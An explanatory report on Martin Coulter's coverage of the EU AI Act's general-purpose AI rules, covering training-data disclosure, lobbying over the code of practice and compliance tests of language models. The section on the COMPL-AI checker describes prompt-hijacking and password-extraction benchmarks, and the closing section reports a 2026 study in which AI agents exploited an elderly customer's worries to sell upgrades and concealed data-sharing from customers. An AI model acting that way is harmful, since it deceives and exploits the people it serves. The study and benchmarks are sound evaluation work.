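# Martin Coulter's reporting on the EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose AI, 2024–2025

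## The articles and the rules they cover

Martin Coulter is a technology journalist in London who covered the European Union's AI Act, first for Reuters and then for Sifted, a news site about European startups. Reuters hired him from Insider in October 2022. According to Roush (2022), in *Reuters hires Coulter to cover European tech*, he had spent three years at Insider, mainly covering Google, and had revealed allegations of bullying inside its AI division, DeepMind. Before Insider, he wrote for the Financial Times and The Guardian. He was a European technology correspondent at Reuters when Sifted recruited him, according to the business journalism site Talking Biz News. On 2 January 2025, Coulter announced on Bluesky that he would start as Sifted's news editor the following week. The festival SXSW London still listed him in that job in June 2026.

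The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of uses outright and sets conditions for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter deals with general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which underlie products such as ChatGPT. Most of Coulter's reporting on the Act concerns that chapter. Five articles under his name follow the law from its signature to the last weeks before the GPAI duties began:

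- 13 June 2024, Reuters: *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency*, an analysis of the duty to disclose what data went into a model.
- 20 September 2024, Reuters: *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act*, an analysis of lobbying over the code of practice, the document that spells out how companies can meet the GPAI duties.
- 16 October 2024, Reuters: *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls*, an exclusive on a tool that tested prominent models against the Act.
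- 24 February 2025, Sifted: *EU's AI Act could soon be tweaked*, a short news item on a review that might lead to changes in the law.
- 30 June 2025, Sifted, with Maya Dharampal-Hornby: *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout*, an exclusive on an open letter from founders and investors.

Sifted ran other stories on the Act in the same period that Coulter did not write or that can't be clearly attributed to him. Miriam Partington wrote *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* in March 2025. Two follow-ups to the open letter, *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* and *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act*, are credited only to Sifted in the copies reposted by the Italian site BeBeez.

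Coulter does not seem to have written an article about the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises GPAI models, but his articles on other subjects refer to it. His February 2025 item does so without naming the Office. It quotes Lucilla Sioli, whom it describes as overseeing AI and digital industry for the Commission. The quotation came from the specialist news service MLex, where Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI Act to be reviewed but no major changes expected*, identified her as the Office's director.

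### Which models and which companies

The AI Act defines a GPAI model by its breadth. A model qualifies if it shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different products. This test is rather vague, so the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, add a rule of thumb. The European Commission repeats it in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the spring of 2025. Under this rule, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, without people labelling the examples. The parameter threshold is low, and a model that works only with text, or only with images, can also qualify if the medium is flexible enough.

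The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. They apply whether or not the company charges for the model and wherever it has its headquarters, so OpenAI in San Francisco has the same duties as Mistral in Paris. A company that builds its model into its own product has normally placed the model on the market too, even if it never sells the model separately. The one exception is for models used purely for internal processes, and it applies only if the use does not affect people's rights and the model poses no systemic risk.

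It is less clear how the rules apply to fine-tuning. Thousands of businesses further train another company's model for their own purposes, and some may become providers of a new model by doing so. The Commission called this a difficult question "with potentially large economic implications". In early 2025 it gave a partial answer, which was that such a provider's basic duties should cover only the modification. The provider could, for instance, add a description of its changes to the existing documentation.

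The Act also separates models from systems, a distinction that news coverage often blurs. The GPAI rules apply to the model itself, however people use it, while the rules for systems depend on the use. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the model's developer is responsible for the model and the software firm is responsible for the tool, which is a high-risk system. A company that develops both the model and the tool must meet both sets of obligations.

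### What providers have to do

Article 53 gives every GPAI provider four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give information to downstream developers, the companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand the model and can meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

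The training-content summary is the only one of these four that the law expressly requires providers to make public, which helps explain why the first of Coulter's five articles is about it. Providers can give documentation to regulators and business customers in confidence, but competitors can read a public summary, as can authors and film studios who may want to know whether a company used their work. Coulter described training data as "one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets".

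Providers of a smaller group of models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, which means large-scale harm from the most capable models or others with a comparable impact. The European Commission's examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and an autonomous model that people have trouble controlling. The Act uses training computation as a proxy for this risk and presumes that a model belongs in the group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission said that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies were developing models of this class.

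The Commission accepts that computation is a rough proxy for danger. A model below the threshold may pose systemic risk because very many people use it, or because of the software and tools that developers attach to it. The Commission can therefore designate further models individually, using criteria such as the number of users or the results of capability tests. It can also change the threshold as the technology advances. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so they can often know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold.

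For these models Article 55 adds four things to the basic list:

- evaluations of the model;
- assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, including risks that arise during development;
- tracking and reporting of serious incidents;
- adequate cybersecurity, both for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Open-source models are partly exempt from the Act, and Coulter's coverage of the exemption starts with the argument over it. *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) described a leaked compromise proposal. Reuters published the article on 7 December 2023, the second day of talks between lawmakers and governments on the final text. Under the proposal, the Act would not have applied to free and open-source releases, which anyone may use and modify, except in cases such as high-risk systems or banned uses. The article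 named two European open-source companies, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, that had criticised earlier proposals to regulate the technology.

For GPAI models, the exemption in the finished law is much narrower than that wording suggests. A provider is exempt from the first two duties, documentation for the authorities and information for downstream developers, if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. It still needs a copyright policy and a training-content summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Commission reasons that once a company has openly released a powerful model, others can remove or bypass its safeguards, so the provider may have to assess and reduce the risks before release.

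### The AI Office and the code of practice

The Commission created the AI Office before the formal votes on the AI Act. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* took effect on 21 February 2024, about two and a half months after negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act. The decision cites the need to start preparing as soon as possible. On 29 May 2024, about two weeks before the first of the five articles, Euronews reported that the Commission had announced the Office's set-up and that Sioli would lead it.

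The Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology, not an independent agency. The decision provided for its officials to come from staff already in that department. Its tasks include developing tests and benchmarks for GPAI models, watching for unforeseen risks, investigating possible breaches of the rules, and encouraging and facilitating codes of practice.

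The code of practice matters because Articles 53 and 55 are short. The law requires "adequate" cybersecurity and a "sufficiently detailed" summary without specifying what meets those standards, and the code fills in much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly a thousand participants. They could not decide some matters, including the definition of a GPAI model, the systemic-risk threshold and the level of fines.

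Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that its measures are adequate, effective and proportionate. If the European Commission approves a code by an implementing act, following it becomes a recognised way to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU. Even then, the Commission explained, the code gives no presumption of conformity, so the regulator does not have to start by assuming that a signatory meets the law. The AI Office may take a signature into account in its monitoring, and the Commission may count a company's commitments in its favour when it sets a fine.

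The Commission received the finished code and published it on 10 July 2025. According to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies*, from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then confirmed the code as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than non-signatories would have, which gave companies a practical reason to lobby over the code's wording.

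### The original timetable

Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states, endorsed it in May. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the two institutions signed it on 13 June 2024. Coulter's data-transparency article has the same date. Most of the law did not apply immediately. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the schedule legislators set in 2024, and a transitional rule in Article 111 sets a later date for older models.

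| Date | What begins under the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI duties for new models; fines for banned uses |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the GPAI duties, including fines; most high-risk rules |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the transition for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025; high-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

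For their first year, the GPAI rules thus bound companies without any threat of a fine. A provider that released a new model in September 2025 had to meet all the duties that applied to it, but Article 101, which lets the Commission fine GPAI providers, did not yet apply. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, wrote that enforcement would start one year after August 2025 for new models and two years after for existing ones.

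The GPAI dates did not change. The Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and later, as the current text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. The Omnibus also added a ninth ban, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026.

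### Two levels of fine

The Act's highest fines are for banned practices. Under Article 99 they run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2025 Coulter correctly reported these figures and the offences they apply to, naming emotion recognition, facial databases and social scoring. The first two bans are a little narrower than those labels suggest. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and educational institutions, and the ban on facial databases covers only those that companies build or expand by untargeted scraping of images. The bans began that month, but the penalties chapter applied only from 2 August 2025, so for six months the Act banned these practices without imposing fines for them.

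GPAI providers face a lower ceiling of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, again whichever is higher. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a chart of the penalties by the law firm Steptoe, shows the two levels side by side. Under Article 101, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke one of its duties, supplied misleading information, ignored a request for documents or denied the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

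For large companies, the percentage sets the maximum fine, since at both levels it exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A GPAI provider with €100 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €3 billion. Coulter wrote in September 2024 that the biggest technology companies were trying to fend off "the risk of billions of dollars in fines", and fines that large are possible for companies of that size even at the lower rate.

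## Training-data disclosure and the drafting of the code of practice

When Coulter wrote about training data in June 2024, EU legislators had just agreed to make companies summarise it, but the requirement did not yet apply and the format of the summaries was undecided. Coulter reported that the AI Office planned to release a template in early 2025, after consulting interested parties. Until then, both sides could argue about how much detail the template should require.

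AI companies regard their training data as a trade secret. Matthieu Riouf, chief executive of the image-editing firm Photoroom, told Coulter that it would be "a dream come true" to see his competitors' datasets, and that they would feel the same about his. He compared the data to the part of a recipe that a good chef keeps secret.

Rights holders can't easily sue or ask for payment unless they can find out whether a company trained a model on their work. Creators had already sued Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, and some publishers had sold licences, including the Financial Times to OpenAI and News Corp to Google. Coulter also recalled that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had declined to tell the Wall Street Journal whether the company trained its video generator, Sora, on YouTube videos.

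Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, said he favoured more transparency but that others in the industry did not share that view. Dragos Tudorache, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, went much further. Coulter reported that Tudorache thought companies should have to make their datasets public, but quoted him as wanting enough detail for Scarlett Johansson, Beyoncé "or for whoever" to know whether a company had used their work. A company could in principle provide that by answering queries, without publishing the data. An unnamed Commission official spoke only of balancing trade secrets against copyright holders' ability to exercise their rights.

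At a technology conference in Paris that May, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, had argued against regulating early, saying that Europe needed "to innovate before regulating". He was talking about AI rules in general, not about the summary. Coulter added that the French government had privately opposed rules that could make European AI startups less competitive, but he gave no source for this and did not say which rules. Meanwhile, another part of the French state was working out how disclosure could function. In December 2024, a report to the culture ministry's copyright council, CSPLA (2024), included its own summary template.

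### The wording of the duty

Coulter wrote that organisations "deploying" general-purpose models would have to provide "detailed summaries". Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary". Under the Act, a deployer is someone who uses an AI system at work, so OpenAI has to publish a summary as a provider, but a bank whose staff use ChatGPT does not.

"Sufficiently" leaves open what the detail must be sufficient for; Recital 107 says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. But the recital also protects trade secrets and says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It suggests listing the main datasets and giving a narrative account of the rest. This was well short of what Tudorache described, and the legislators had settled it before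 the article appeared.

### What the template requires

The European Commission published its template for summarising training content on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish such summaries took effect. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the AI Office received more than 430 responses to its consultation in 2024 and later took comments from 111 stakeholders on its preliminary approach.

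A provider must first identify itself and the model, and give the rough size of the training data for each type of media. It must then describe its sources, with a level of detail that depends on how confidential the source is:

| Source of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one (more than 3% of the public data of its type); a general description of the others |
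| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of media |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and which services |
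| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

Small and medium-sized companies can list fewer domains, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. The last part covers how the provider removed illegal content and how it respected the opt-outs from text and data mining that EU copyright law lets rights holders declare.

A novelist may learn from the summary that a company scraped a certain website, but not that it copied her book. The Commission reasoned that a list of individual works would go beyond a "summary". It recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that the summary doesn't list, but this is voluntary. The AI Office will not check training data work by work.

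The digital-rights group Open Future, which had proposed its own template, was partly satisfied. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it recognised its own categories of data sources in the Office's template but complained that the Office had replaced exact figures with broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), so two providers can tick the same box even if one used ten thousand times as much data as the other. The domain list also caused trouble, as MLex reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

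### How providers complied

For several months the largest companies published nothing that followed the template. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that the documentation for both models described the training data only very briefly. It found no meaningful summary for either model, or for Mistral's new models.

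For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched systematically for these summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. A fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the template without claiming to follow it. The researchers scored all five against 242 criteria, giving the Swiss summary an A for transparency and Microsoft's document a D.

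The threat of fines seems to have helped. By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, the AI Accountability Lab, the researchers' group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with 46 models that appeared to need a summary and had none. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI had all published some by then.

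These summaries are mostly thin. The lab gave all those it had graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It counts optional fields as mandatory, though, so a C doesn't establish that a company broke the law. Bria's good marks are also partly due to its using only licensed data, about which the template requires little. A more serious problem is in a mandatory field, where the AI Accountability Lab reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, the information a publisher or forum would most want. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that the Commission had since asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

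### Who wanted to write the code

Coulter's article of 20 September 2024 moved from the summary to the code of practice. The Commission had invited companies, academics and others to help draft it, and Coulter reported nearly 1,000 applications, a number that an anonymous source called unusually high. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company had applied. Coulter reported that OpenAI had also applied, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The non-profits Access Now, the Future of Life Institute and Mozilla had also applied.

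Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said companies could continue innovating if the drafters got the code right, but that a code that was "too narrow or too specific" would make this very difficult. Maxime Ricard of Allied for Startups, a network of trade bodies for smaller companies, wanted the obligations to be manageable and, where possible, adapted to startups. Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation, a researcher who later helped grade the summaries, feared that the biggest companies would "water down important transparency mandates".

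### From the first draft to the final code

On 30 September the European Commission (2024) presented the thirteen independent experts who would chair and vice-chair the work, and announced that it expected a final text in April 2025. After an online opening session, the drafting went to four working groups. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists one group on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, which covered its identification and assessment, technical measures against it, and governance measures against it. Those three groups worked on rules that would bind only the developers of the most capable models.

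The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and a second on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. According to the European Commission, the chairs tried in the second draft, among other things, to make the commitments proportionate to the provider's size. This was roughly what Ricard had asked for. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March, and the chairs took comments on it until the 30th.

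The code should have been ready by 2 May 2025 under the Act, but it was late. In early June, Kroet (2025) wrote in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission now expected it before August. It appeared on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

The final code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form for recording the required information about a model. The copyright chapter sets out what a provider's copyright policy should contain, including how its crawlers should treat opt-outs. Both chapters are for all GPAI providers. The safety and security chapter, by far the longest, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The training-content summary has its own mandatory template outside the code, so a company cannot avoid the summary by declining to sign the code.

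### Did companies dilute the rules?

The September article was headlined *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act*. The companies could not change the Act itself, because legislators had finished the text and a voluntary code cannot amend a law, but they could still influence how strictly the Commission would read it. The article offers little direct evidence that they wanted a weaker reading. It cites de Champris's remark, Gahntz's warning and the fact that companies had applied to join a process to which the Commission had invited them. No company named in the article asked on the record for the removal of any particular obligation.

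Better evidence came on 30 April 2025, when two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews with participants and on lobby papers, some of them confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU.

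The investigation also described how access differed. Model developers attended workshops with the chairs, and fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. Some 350 other organisations could not attend, and the groups' sources said they never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. The European Commission had announced the special workshops for providers, so their existence doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers. Both descriptions can be accurate, because developers were a minority in the plenary but met the chairs without the other stakeholders in the workshops.

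Changes between drafts are better evidence than access alone of whether the companies got what they wanted. The investigation found that Google and Microsoft had argued, in identical words, for moving "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the list of systemic risks that providers must assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft made that change, and the final code did not reverse it. The four risks it requires providers to assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

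The copyright commitments also became weaker during drafting. Under earlier drafts, signatories would have carried out due diligence on datasets they obtained from others. The third draft reduced this to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final chapter has no such measure. The final text is stricter than the third draft on infringing output, however. It calls for proportionate technical safeguards to prevent such output, whereas the third draft asked for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of it.

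The order of events suggests that the request led to the concession, but the chairs may have had their own reasons, and the politics had changed. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) noted that EU policy had turned towards competitiveness and simpler rules after the Act's adoption. The US government was also pressing the Commission. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US mission to the EU had sent a letter opposing the code.

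Some of the Act's negotiators thought the drafts of the code fell short of it. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament wrote that the code was "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the agreed text, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Days later, major copyright holders said the third draft set the bar too low to help them meaningfully, Fortune (2025) reported.

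Industry, by contrast, argued that the code demanded more than the Act did. After the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Despite the concessions, CCIA Europe said the final version still placed a disproportionate burden on AI providers.

So "dilute" fairly described what the largest companies pushed for, and the text moved their way on discrimination and third-party datasets. It is much harder to show that the resulting text is weaker than the Act itself, because the Act never said in detail what providers had to do.

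### Who signed

Most of the leading developers signed the code, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*), OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Google signed with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta had made a similar objection about scope to the drafts, so the changes since the winter had evidently not satisfied it.

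Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the transparency or copyright chapters. Blankvoort and colleagues note that it deliberately left out the transparency chapter.

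## The October 2024 test of AI models against the Act

Just over two weeks after the Commission presented the experts who would draft the code, Coulter reported on an early attempt to measure how far existing models met the Act. In his exclusive of 16 October 2024, *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls*, he wrote that some of the most prominent models were "falling short of European regulations" in areas such as cybersecurity and discriminatory output. The data came from the "Large Language Model (LLM) Checker", which tests models that process and produce text. The Swiss startup LatticeFlow AI built it with the university ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an AI research institute in Sofia.

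In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) turned the Act into 12 requirements that they could try to measure, and tested 12 models. Nine were openly released models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and the Chinese company 01.AI. The other three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The framework has 27 benchmarks, or standardised tests, according to INSAIT's launch statement (2024). The researchers had no access to the models' training data and only limited access to the closed models, so they ran at most 23 benchmarks, somewhat fewer than Coulter's "dozens of categories" suggests.

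### From a principle to a score

Recital 27 of the Act lists ethical principles for AI. The researchers worked with six of them and left out a seventh, accountability, which they said the Act mentions but does not define. One of the six, human agency and oversight, concerns how people use and supervise a whole system, so it led to no test of the model itself. The other five all count towards a model's final score. For Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta released in 2023, the calculation went like this:

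1. Under the principle of technical robustness and safety, AI systems should resist attempts to alter their use for unlawful purposes.
2. From this principle and two articles of the Act, the researchers derived a requirement that they called cyberattack resilience. Article 15 deals with the security of high-risk systems and Article 55 with that of GPAI models with systemic risk.
3. They chose two benchmarks for this requirement. Tensor Trust is a collection of attacks that people wrote while playing an online game. The model guards a password and should grant access only to a user who types it, so an attacker wins by getting in without the password or by getting the model to reveal it. The second benchmark, LLM RuLES, consists of 14 scenarios in which the model has to follow fixed rules, for example to keep a secret or referee a game of rock-paper-scissors.
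4. Each benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Llama 2 13B withstood 42% of the Tensor Trust attacks and passed 36% of the rule tests, so it scored 0.42 and 0.36.
5. The average of those two scores, 0.39, is the model's score for cyberattack resilience. It scored 0.58 for robustness, which includes whether spelling mistakes in a question change the answer. Averaging the two requirements gives 0.49 for the principle, and averaging all five principles gives 0.74 for the model.

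The researchers used simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements.

### The scores in the article

On the leaderboard that LatticeFlow published that day, models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all had averages of 0.75 or above. Coulter reported that Claude 3 Opus had the highest, 0.89. He also picked out four low scores, and the paper's tables show what lay behind them:

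| Area in the article | Model | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory output | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.46 | Average of 0.83 for judging incomes and 0.08 for recommendations |
| Discriminatory output | Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 0.37 | Average of 0.68 and 0.06 on the same two tests |
| Prompt hijacking | Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.42 | Share of Tensor Trust attacks that failed |
| Prompt hijacking | Mistral's 8x7B Instruct | 0.38 | Share of Tensor Trust attacks that failed |

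The income test measures how much a model's judgement of people's income depends on their sex. The recommendation test compares what a model recommends to people with different protected characteristics. Every model did badly on the recommendation test, where the best score was 0.41. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.51 for discrimination overall, not much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.46, which Coulter called "relatively low". Readers of the article could easily have mistaken a weakness shared by all the tested models for a problem with two of them.

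The averages in the article also differ from those in the paper, where GPT-4 Turbo came first with 0.84, Claude 3 Opus came second with 0.82, and several models fell below 0.75. The education company DeepLearning.AI noted the mismatch in its summary, *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, which listed a leaderboard average of 0.89 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. It put Google's Gemma-2-9B last with 0.72. Google is not among the five developers that Coulter listed.

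The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that the leaderboard averages left out a test for watermarks, hidden signals that identify a text as AI-generated. Article 50 requires providers to mark such text in a machine-readable way. None of the models had a built-in watermark, so they all scored zero on this test in the paper. Without that zero, the paper's figures give averages of 0.89 for both leading models and at least 0.75 for all twelve, which matches what Coulter reported.

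An average can also hide a serious weakness. A hypothetical model that scored 1.00 for privacy, 0.98 for social and environmental well-being, 0.90 for transparency, 0.90 for robustness and 0.32 for fairness would average 0.82, the same as a model that scored 0.82 on everything. An employer choosing a model to screen job applicants would be unwise to treat the two as equal.

In the test, every model scored at least 0.99 for privacy and 0.96 for social and environmental well-being, so these two principles added almost 0.4 to each model's average. The privacy scores mean little because the researchers could not see the training data and checked only whether the models would reproduce passages from certain copyrighted books or supply certain people's email addresses. A model could pass after memorising plenty of other protected material.

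### What the scores could show

The Act set no pass mark for any of these tests. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledged that without compliance standards they could not firmly conclude from their scores whether a model complied. They also wrote that COMPL-AI was not an official audit tool and that they did not aim to rank models, which is hard to reconcile with a public leaderboard. They still concluded that none of the 12 models fully complied, mainly because the developers had disclosed too little about their training and data.

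The phrase "falling short of European regulations" was also premature, because the GPAI duties had not taken effect and the code did not yet exist, even as a draft.

Another difficulty is that the tool combines rules for high-risk systems with rules for GPAI models. The cybersecurity requirement, for example, comes from the rules for high-risk systems and for GPAI models with systemic risk. Llama 2 13B, a small model, is almost certainly far below the computation threshold for systemic risk, so its weak defence against hijacking would matter under these rules mainly if someone built it into a high-risk system. The paper relied on a recital about systemic risk for discrimination by GPAI models, and the final code did not include discrimination among the risks providers must assess. Most of the duties in Article 53 concern documents and policies, which nobody can check by questioning a model.

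The four low scores that Coulter quoted all belonged to models whose developers had since released newer ones. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, was in the same test and withstood 57% of the password attacks, compared with 42% for Llama 2 13B. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also come out by the summer, but neither was among the paper's 12 models.

The scores were more useful for comparing models with one another and finding weak spots. Qwen1.5 72B, for instance, had the second-best score for general capabilities among the open models but the worst of all 12 models for discrimination, so a developer could not assume that a more capable model would be fairer. Petar Tsankov, LatticeFlow's chief executive, told Coulter that the results were positive overall and gave companies a roadmap for adjusting their models.

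### The fine, the wording and the people quoted

Coulter wrote that companies "failing to comply with the AI Act" would face fines of €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover. That is the maximum for banned practices, and breaches of the GPAI or high-risk rules carry a lower one. COMPL-AI's requirements were drawn from the GPAI and high-risk rules and did not cover banned practices, so the article gave the wrong level of fine for the shortcomings it described.

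Copies of the article differ on how EU officials viewed the tool. Those on the Indian news site ThePrint and Voice of America's site describe it as "supported by European Union officials", while the Reuters copies in Malaysia's The Star and Insurance Journal (2024) say it "has been welcomed by European Union officials". None of the four carries a correction notice.

Both versions quote a Commission spokesperson who welcomed the study and the platform as a "first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements. Coulter added that the Commission could not verify external tools, although the tool's developers had kept it informed. The only other person he quoted was Tsankov, and none of the five model developers commented. An independent evaluator might have pointed out the missing pass mark or the mixture of rules.

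The two research institutes were not independent of LatticeFlow either. According to Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?*, Martin Vechev runs a laboratory at ETH Zurich, founded INSAIT and co-founded LatticeFlow with Tsankov. Both men also co-wrote the paper.

### Later compliance tests

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have continued to develop *COMPL-AI*. Its project page lists 23 benchmarks "and growing", which now run on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute.

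After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, LatticeFlow AI tested two smaller "distilled" versions, made by training existing models from Meta and Alibaba on R1's output. The two versions ranked lowest on the leaderboard for cybersecurity. INSAIT announced "significant compliance gaps", but there was still no legal standard for measuring compliance, and the full R1 model might have scored differently.

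COMPL-AI mostly puts fixed questions to a model on its own, whereas a 2026 study by the Dutch non-profit Aithos had 12 leading models act as agents in simulated workplaces, with tools such as email, calendars and customer records. The study appeared on 27 May, according to the French site ActuIA, and drew press coverage in early June. In each of ten scenarios, the model could do what it was asked only by breaking a particular rule. Six of the rules came from the AI Act and four from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A second AI system played the user and pressed the model to go ahead. Three AI judges read the conversation alongside the legal text and decided whether the model had complied. Human reviewers, including lawyers, corrected the verdicts where necessary.

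Over more than 3,000 runs, average compliance ranged from 7% to 54%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best, and the model from Mistral, the only European developer in the test, complied in 12% of runs. These percentages are not comparable with the 2024 leaderboard averages, because this test was designed to overcome the models' refusals. A model that refuses half of the unlawful requests under those conditions may still be safer than one that scored 0.89 on COMPL-AI.

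In one scenario, routine notices about a low battery and a software update worried an elderly customer, and the agent had instructions to try to sell upgrades to everyone. All the models used her worries to press for a sale, which Aithos counted as the banned practice of exploiting a vulnerable person. The models sometimes resisted in other scenarios. When a financial company instructed the agent to hide its data-sharing partnerships from a customer, Claude Opus 4.7 questioned the instructions every time but still complied in 8% of runs.

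Every model also failed a scenario in which a team leader asked for an overview of employees' engagement, drawn from their workplace messages. Aithos treated producing the overview as a breach of the ban on inferring emotions at work. That reading is doubtful, because the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The models may therefore have failed for analysing written messages in a way that this part of the Act allows.

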